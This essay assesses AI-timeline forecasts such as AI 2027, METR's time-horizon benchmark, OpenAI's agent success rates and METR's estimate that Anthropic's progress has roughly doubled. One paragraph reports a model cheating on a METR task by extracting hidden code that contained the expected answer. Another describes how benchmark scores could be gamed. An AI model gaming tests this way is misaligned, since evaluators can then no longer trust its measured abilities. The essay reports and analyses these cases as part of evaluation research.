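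The authors also pointed to the faster doublings in METR's data since 2024, but with so few data points, a one-time jump to a faster, steady rate would look the same as acceleration. They also took it as a sign of acceleration that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. But METR dates each model by its public release. If companies once held a model back for seven months and now wait only one, recent progress looks faster than it was. Lifland agreed and withdrew the argument.

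That leaves an intuition about which tasks are hard. The intuition may be right, but it doesn't imply 10% or any other number.

### How well the model fits the past

METR's graph had 11 data points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and could barely tell the fits apart. One had shrinking doublings and reached an infinite horizon by 2030. The other sped up more gently and gave a horizon of a few months at the same date. He then drew six curves that someone could defend, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the data, and read off when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed:

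| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Jurkovic's shrinking curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-term pace | 2031 | 2035 |
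| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these. Mowshowitz replied that everyone already knew the data allowed many futures, and that the simplest fits still made 2028 or 2029 a prominent possibility. That is fair as far as it goes, but five of the six curves assume that growth stays steady or accelerates for years, and the data can't tell us whether it will.

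The authors' own middle curves matched the past worse than titotal's fits did, partly because of how they modelled AI's speed-up of research. They applied the speed-up to every curve, so even the one labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially. Their formula raised the pace of algorithmic progress smoothly from 1.1 times its unaided rate in 2025 to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. titotal ran the formula backwards and found that it implied research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was 3% to 30%. Mowshowitz accepted this criticism, though he thought AI's help might grow much faster than it had so far.

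In December 2025 the AI Futures Project reported a mistake in that formula. The forecasters had meant to scale up only the extra speed that AI provides, the 0.1 in 1.1, and the program scaled up the whole number. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the speed should have been

(1.1 − 1) × √((8.5 − 1) / (1.1 − 1)) + 1 = 1.87,

but the program used

1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06.

The mistake affected the model's median by about nine months. It also explains titotal's odd result, because the intended formula never falls below 1 when run backwards, so it gives a speed-up since 2022 of at most 10%. He had found that result six months before the authors reported the mistake.

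The gaps method had a different problem, because its program never uses the curve in the appendix. That S-shaped curve, fitted to past RE-Bench scores, predicts that AI will max out the test in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic instead entered their own ranges, September 2025 to January 2031 and August 2025 to November 2026. They had also assumed that the curve tops out at a score of 2.0. When titotal fitted the top to the data, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached. Lifland reasonably replied that a ceiling of about 0.5 must be wrong, since reference solutions score 1.0. But he agreed that the appendix should have said clearly that the forecasters had adjusted the dates by judgement, and that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model.

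titotal also asked where a graph in the margin of *AI 2027* had come from. It showed the horizon curving upwards through METR's data to a superhuman coder in early 2027, and members of the team had shared versions of it online when new AI models landed near the line. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, not 10%. Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the curve, which was only meant to give a rough idea. When he compared it with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it didn't represent them. New results that fell on the line were therefore not evidence for the model, whatever they showed about AI.

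### Can a bad model be worse than none?

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but they did not accept his verdict. They said that they also wanted more data, but that a model limited to what people have measured would leave out some of the most important influences on the date, such as AI's effect on research. They called theirs the "least bad" model available and said that publishing it let others see where the dates came from and improve on them. They pointed out that the May 2025 update still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and a chance above 10% without the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. They first wrote that titotal's points would not move their median much, then edited the reply to say that the points might.

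Mowshowitz thought titotal was judging a forecast about human society by the standards of physics. He argued that people have to make decisions anyway, and without an explicit model they will use a hunch that nobody can check. He would have kept something like the trend method, with more uncertainty about when acceleration starts and how strong it is, and would have used the list of gaps only as an aid to thinking. In his view, none of the criticisms overturned the central idea that AI could soon speed up its own development. They did affect the dates, and he thought even a year or two mattered.

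A commenter on LessWrong was less satisfied with this defence, arguing that "least bad" is not the same as good enough. He said that extending a measured trend is very different from choosing curves that agree with your intuitions, even if your intuitions have a good record. Lifland mostly agreed. He had hesitated to add a warning to the forecast because he feared that readers would dismiss something he found informative. In December 2025 he and his colleagues added one, which says that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

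The argument continued on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a contributor who works on AI governance wrote that carrying on as normal also depends on a forecast, usually an unstated one in which nothing much happens, and that even a flawed model can improve on it. Others replied with examples of models that had done harm. The economist Paul Samuelson predicted that Soviet output would overtake America's, and the economics paper *Growth in a Time of Debt* helped politicians justify austerity in Europe until other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Gregory Lewis, another commenter, concluded that anyone who wants to use models should collect many different ones, including some in which progress stalls, and give the one behind *AI 2027* very little weight.

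The debt paper did damage because its numbers made a weak argument look like a measurement, and the graphs in *AI 2027* carry the same risk. But titotal and Peter Johnson could correct the model only because its code was public, and they could not have checked a hunch in the same way. The model was therefore worth publishing, though it was weak support for 2027 in particular.

### The rebuilt model

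By December 2025 the team had replaced it with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which uses one method instead of two and no longer relies on RE-Bench. The new model is built around "effective compute", which treats better algorithms as though they were extra computing power. It projects how quickly effective compute will grow, allowing for limits on chips, money and staff, and uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an AI needs to replace a company's entire coding staff. The team calls such an AI an automated coder.

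The model has two further stages. In the first, AI improves its "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) until it matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research by itself. The outcome of the second depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of ability can take less time than the last, even without more chips. If it doesn't, the intelligence explosion dies down and further progress has to wait for more computing power. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusted this part of the model less than the part about coding.

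The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The authors say that this came mostly from better modelling of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and that the new modelling changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. The speed-ups turned out to be the part of the model that most needed fixing. In June, Lifland and Kokotajlo had called their size reasonable, but had not had time to look closely at what titotal said about them.

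They kept the faster-than-exponential curve, though users can switch it off. They argue that AI will eventually outdo people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must eventually become infinite. In April they had mentioned this argument without relying on it, because METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats a person. An AI could be better than any human at year-long tasks and still fail at most of them. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that the curve must bend upwards at some point, not that the bend has started or how sharp it will be. The forecasters also say that only some of the model's inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

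In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved much closer to titotal's position. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and different assumptions about the curve can lead to vastly different dates. They added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs.

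Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2, the doubling time of the remainder at 5 months, and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

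This deals with one of the old problems, the date's sensitivity to the threshold chosen. If an automated coder needs an uplift of 32 instead of 20, the date moves by less than four months. In the trend method with constant doubling, replacing Jurkovic's required horizon with Lifland's moves it by more than two years. But the result now depends on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. METR's study found only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's employees gave estimates that averaged about 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date in spring 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027. The doubling time matters as much. If it is ten months instead of five, his own starting point leads to early 2030.

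The other new method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. In December the AI Futures Project had been wary of this idea. It calculated that revenue of about $20 billion, growing fourfold every year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, but cautioned that every earlier technology boom had eventually levelled off and that nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is some reassurance, because the uplift and revenue methods don't depend on METR's tasks. But the same three people chose the inputs for each method, and all three methods assume that a recent trend will continue. After weighing everything, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, with a one-in-ten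 chance of it coming after 2070. The team has since moved its dates earlier, mainly because of a new METR report, as Zvi recounts in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

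## Do test results show what AI can do in real work?

The AI Futures Project has called METR's time-horizon test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Nathan Witkin quotes this line in *Against the METR graph*, but thinks we can infer almost nothing from the test about where AI is heading. METR uses software tasks it prepared in advance, while the forecasts depend on how well AI can do the messier work of building better AI inside a company. Until September 2026, people outside the companies had no detailed figures on that work. OpenAI and Google have since published some, and AI appears to perform much worse in them than in METR's chart.

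### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times skilled people on its tasks, then has AI agents attempt the same ones. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent gets its own curve, which shows how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The curve is logistic, which means that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

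A model's measured horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures give a k of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third.

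To place the curve, METR needs tasks that an AI can do and tasks that it can't, but it has few long ones. Timing one person on a 16-hour task takes two working days. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks in the original set that took people between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore lengthen its models' horizons by training them for such contests. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

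The larger set soon became too easy as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as nearly saturated, with too few tasks that the best models cannot do. That month METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, twice the figure for the best model of two months earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every four months. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, whom the journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

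Witkin also objects to the human completion times, which he says come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If those people took twice as long as typical programmers would, every horizon on the chart would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The error would distort the trend only if that multiple grew with task length, which could easily happen when METR has to guess the times for the longest tasks.

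Cheating can also make test results hard to interpret. When METR (2026) began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on which runs it classed as cheating and how it treated them.

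Cotra wonders whether time horizons still make sense for work that takes weeks. Someone who spends an hour on a bug has to keep the entire problem in mind, so the work can't usefully be split among several people. A month of software work divides fairly well, and a year of it nearly always consists of smaller projects. If long projects were just collections of short tasks, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. Still, her argument partly supports the AI Futures Project's belief that long horizons get easier to extend. It also suggests that horizons will stop being a useful measure well before they reach the ten years that Lifland once required of a superhuman coder.

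### What a 50% bar leaves out

In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and many people on social media panicked. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI, and that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address it. At 80% success, the model's horizon was about four hours. He also stressed that the graph covers only software. An AI that can do a 16-hour programming task may still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

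Marcus complains that nobody has data for success rates of 95% or 99%. The curve for Opus 4.5 gives a rough idea of what they might look like:

| Success rate | Length of task for a person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 95% | About 2 minutes | Same curve, extended |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Same curve, extended |

The last two rows are much less certain than the first two, because a curve that fits well in the middle can be badly wrong at the ends. But they show why someone who needs an AI to be right nearly every time might find a five-hour horizon unimpressive.

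Requiring a higher success rate lowers the whole line on METR's chart without making it much flatter. Marcus and Witkin both accept that the line for 80% success has a similar shape. If horizons doubled every four months and the curve of success rate against task length kept its steepness, AI would reach any given horizon at 80% success about 14 months after reaching it at 50%, and at 99% nearly four years after. On those assumptions, Marcus's objection about reliability adds years to a forecast but not decades.

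A 50% success rate can mean that an AI does half the tasks every time or every task half the time. Cotra reports that of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved four reliably and another ten only some of the time. A user who can check answers automatically could rerun the AI on those ten until an attempt passed. With even odds on each independent attempt, three attempts produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. Without a check, the user has no easy way to choose among the three answers.

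### Work that no program can check

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes its list of differences. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and sensible value judgements. None of the tasks involves working or competing with other agents, few require the AI to conserve a scarce resource, and very few penalize a mistake. Lee adds that real tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the finished work is any good.

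These differences matter more because AI companies don't train their models equally well on both kinds of work. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, works best where a program can check the answer quickly, so METR's original tasks measure AI on the work where training helps most. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the same warning about its November study of progress at Anthropic, which might overstate the real gains because it relied on an index of easily verified tasks.

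METR has since tried to widen its tests. It published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that required judgement.

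In one of those tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees did not consider a single AI-designed test useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, when models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That is a good deal of improvement in a year, and both findings can be true if the bar is lower than the standard for a test that METR would actually use.

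In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 in September, one of its five tests already used a collection of rated conceptual arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Someone has to read and judge each answer, so results will accumulate slowly, and a change of judges can be mistaken for a change in the models.

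A group of researchers, most of its core team at Princeton, tested judgement more directly. They asked the people who had written two unpublished AI papers to write down their research questions, then gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to work on them. The same people reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of results from poor or synthetic data. When their own AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats. They also left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

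Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the failures are also likely to last longer than others. A program can detect an unspent budget, so a company could train an agent not to leave one. It is much less obvious how to train an agent to recognise which of its ideas deserves another day of work.

Automatic checking of answers does not guarantee progress either. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the contest to compare the cost of progress by people and by AI. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. Six AI models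 then tried to improve on an already very fast version, with budgets of up to $10,000 each. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that AI was more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. METR calls the figure for human costs very uncertain, and newer models may do better. But the models tested stopped finding useful improvements before people did, even though they had an exact measure of success.

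Agents can be very useful when someone else has already decided what the result should be. OpenAI and its academic partners described eight projects in which agents updated or rewrote scientific software. One new program did in 15 minutes what had taken 15 and a half hours. But the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, so much of the human effort moved from writing code to checking it, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*.

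### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI has the best published evidence on real research work. For *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company had an AI classifier review its researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but researchers often had to help. They stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

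OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration*, that reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more that the Russian technology site iXBT gives in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

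| Type of work | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models for users | 25% |

The 29% is important for recursive self-improvement because new models are trained and tested in these environments. METR's models had difficulty designing tests, which is a related task.

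The figures don't divide simply into high rates for work that a program can check and low rates for work that needs judgement. Code for running models has the lowest rate in the table, even though it is fairly easy to test. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents managed 69% of communication work, which is hard to score automatically. The types of work probably also differ in length and in how much an agent has to know about the company's own systems, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the human skills that AI has yet to learn.

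OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes. The success rate could rise because researchers learn what agents do well and delegate more of it, or fall because they come to trust agents with harder problems. Reported success rates may also be too high, since TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

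### Are real-work horizons falling behind?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that the best-known charts in AI are wrong about real work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for requests that were unclear or impossible and for tools that didn't work.

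METR has not measured the horizons of all the newest models, so Naam estimates them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every five extra points on the index. The estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the real-work figure at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The original *AI 2027* projection is more than 100 times too long. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart or the scenario would predict.

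The gap is large even without converting one index to another. METR did measure Mythos Preview, and its four hours at 80% success is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although OpenAI's figure is for agents in use months later.

Part of the gap may come from different ways of counting human time. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the task's field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for such an expert, a task that METR would count as ten hours might count as one. That would explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of three or four to be explained by other causes. But the difference in counting would explain none of the gap if the classifier estimates times for someone outside the field. OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time "a human" would take.

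The measures of success differ too. A METR task is self-contained and has a solution that a program can check, but a researcher's request may be vague, leave out a fact that every colleague knows, or be impossible. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam made his allowance for this reason, and he says the uncertainty about its size doesn't change his main conclusions much.

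Naam acknowledges that the forecasters had expected such a gap. Lifland's ten-year requirement for a superhuman coder already allowed for real work to be about 20 times harder than METR's tests. A gap of 33 or 41 times exceeds that allowance by only about one doubling.

A low starting point would not delay the forecasts by much. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real-work horizons doubled every four months, they would reach the chart's present level in about 20 months. Naam concedes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. His case against short timelines therefore depends on slow growth. Because Google has published figures for only one period, the evidence for slow growth has to come from OpenAI.

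OpenAI's agents improved quickly at some tasks. In March they completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. If progress was steady, they passed 23% on the longer tasks after three or four months, so the length of task they could do at that success rate doubled about as fast as METR's chart would predict.

Progress looks slower at higher success rates. Suppose that METR's type of curve applies to OpenAI's tasks, and that the two groups of tasks had typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon then rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, doubling every 19 months. The agents would be improving much faster at occasionally finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing short ones, which agrees with Naam and would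 make Marcus's complaint about reliability more serious than METR's chart suggests.

The 80% result is fragile, though, because all four of OpenAI's percentages are well below 80. If the October figure for two-to-four-hour tasks had been 50% instead of 46%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes and a doubling time of less than five months. A modest change in the tasks researchers delegated could produce that difference of four percentage points. OpenAI's figures for other lengths of task gave Naam more data, but he compares growth over only four months, in which METR's trend would predict about one doubling.

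The data therefore clearly show that agents do much worse at real research work than on METR's tests, but they are only weak evidence that agents are improving more slowly at it. If the 80% horizon really doubles every 19 months, closing the 33-fold gap would take about eight years instead of 20 months.

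## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

OpenAI's figures count only tasks that agents finish on their own. But an agent that often fails can still save a researcher time if checking and fixing its work takes less time than starting from scratch. AI could therefore be speeding up research a great deal despite its low success rates. Short-timeline forecasts depend on that speed-up, and METR published an estimate of it on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data.

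### An old idea that people can now test

Marcus complained that *AI 2027* never explains how anyone would build the machines it describes. The scenario's main answer is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better one. Newport dismisses this as a trope from the 1960s, and the statistician I. J. Good did write in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even cleverer machines.

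The loop Good described starts only once a machine has surpassed every human in intelligence, so the decades since he proposed it haven't tested it. The current version starts much earlier, with an assistant that writes code for a human researcher, and we can already check whether companies that use such assistants make faster progress. We can't yet observe whether each improvement will speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner. An AI that doubled the pace of research once and never raised it again would help its makers without starting an intelligence explosion.

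### Why faster coding doesn't mean equally fast progress

Suppose a research project takes ten days. The researcher spends four days writing code, two deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and four waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 days, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take six days, so no coding tool could make this researcher more than about 1.67 times as fast.

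The researcher could start other projects in the meantime, but those also need computing power and must wait if the company's chips are already in use. *AI 2027* allows for this, so in its scenario tens of thousands of superhuman coders make the fictional company's algorithms improve only four times as fast.

Better judgement about which experiments to run eases the shortage of chips. A researcher whose experiments lead to a discovery one time in five needs half as much computing power per discovery as one whose experiments do so one time in ten. So an AI that chose experiments well could get more out of the same chips, while an AI that only wrote code would soon be limited by the supply of chips. For the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, current models' weakness at designing tests and choosing research directions therefore matters more than their weakness at tasks such as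 long coding projects.

Anthropic has reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) agrees that eight times the code isn't eight times the research, but argues that every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. As an illustration, if output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would double it.

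Kwa's argument assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful when a machine can produce pages of code so easily. He says the conclusion is his own and that others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output would not double the company's progress if computing power limited that progress.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR avoided much of this difficulty by measuring the models the research produced instead of the work that went into it. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

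Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, records of which employees had made which advances, and internal surveys, according to a list from METR that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, within an agreed scope that left out particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld some information in a few cases. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

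The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the general score that Naam used for his estimates. METR's published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, Anthropic gained about as many points in one year as in the previous two. The table compares this estimate with the others.

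| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

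METR's overall judgement covers only "well-specified tasks", those with a clear standard of success. It compares Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment agreed with the judgement.

The 1.1 at the bottom of the second row would mean almost no acceleration. The 1.4 for all developers is more troubling, because METR got it by adding data, not by choosing an unusual method. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make 1.9 too high because the earlier pace it is measured against was too slow. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do, which would make the other companies' scores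 a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. METR doesn't know which is right. The difference matters because an acceleration of 1.4 adds about five months of progress to each year, and one of 1.9 adds almost eleven.

The newest models also strongly influence the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in METR's report, whose training ended between July and October. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. They do make a single jump less likely, but three models at the end of a trend line can change its slope a lot, and people outside Anthropic can't test them.

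The true acceleration could be larger than measured. METR notes that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The index could also overstate the acceleration, because it favours tasks that are easy to check. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Training an AI to choose good experiments is a messy task, so METR may have measured a real doubling without measuring the ability most important to the loop.

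### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept adding chips, but its compute growth did not speed up enough to explain the change. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, and that other causes played a large role in late 2025.

The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9 figure. METR could compare the models of 2026 with those of 2024, but it had no identical company without AI to compare with Anthropic, so it had to rule out other causes and ask people how much AI helped them.

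In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered without much thought and because a speed-up for one person doesn't mean an equal speed-up for the whole company.

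METR (2026) had made similar complaints in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It said a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

A twelvefold gain in productivity and a doubling of the pace of progress could both be real. Twelve is about 3.6 doublings, so if the polls were accurate and AI caused all of the acceleration, each doubling of productivity would have raised the pace of progress by only about 21%. Shortages of chips and judgement could easily keep the increase that small. But the polls would be just as compatible with a true fourfold gain in productivity that sped up progress more per doubling, so they are weak evidence of how much of the faster progress AI caused.

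Changes of method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. By April 2026, three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone can't explain why Anthropic has sped up since October 2025. But a second advance of that size, made mostly by people, would look much like AI speeding up research. METR's guess is worth taking seriously because METR saw Anthropic's records of where its advances came from, but nobody else can check those records.

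Employees told METR that AI had sped up research mostly by working with people, not by contributing fully autonomously. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had found that AI working alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training models. METR sees signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. For now, its findings fit OpenAI's data, in which agents help with many long tasks but finish only a minority of them alone.

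### What Anthropic said and what it held back

Anthropic had published lower figures than METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

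"Not yet by a factor of 2" was literally consistent with 1.97, but it gave readers the wrong impression. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told them more, and KSL quotes its verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". The difference matters because Anthropic uses the pace of research to decide when its models need stricter precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that on her reading of Anthropic's safety policy, the company has passed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" level.

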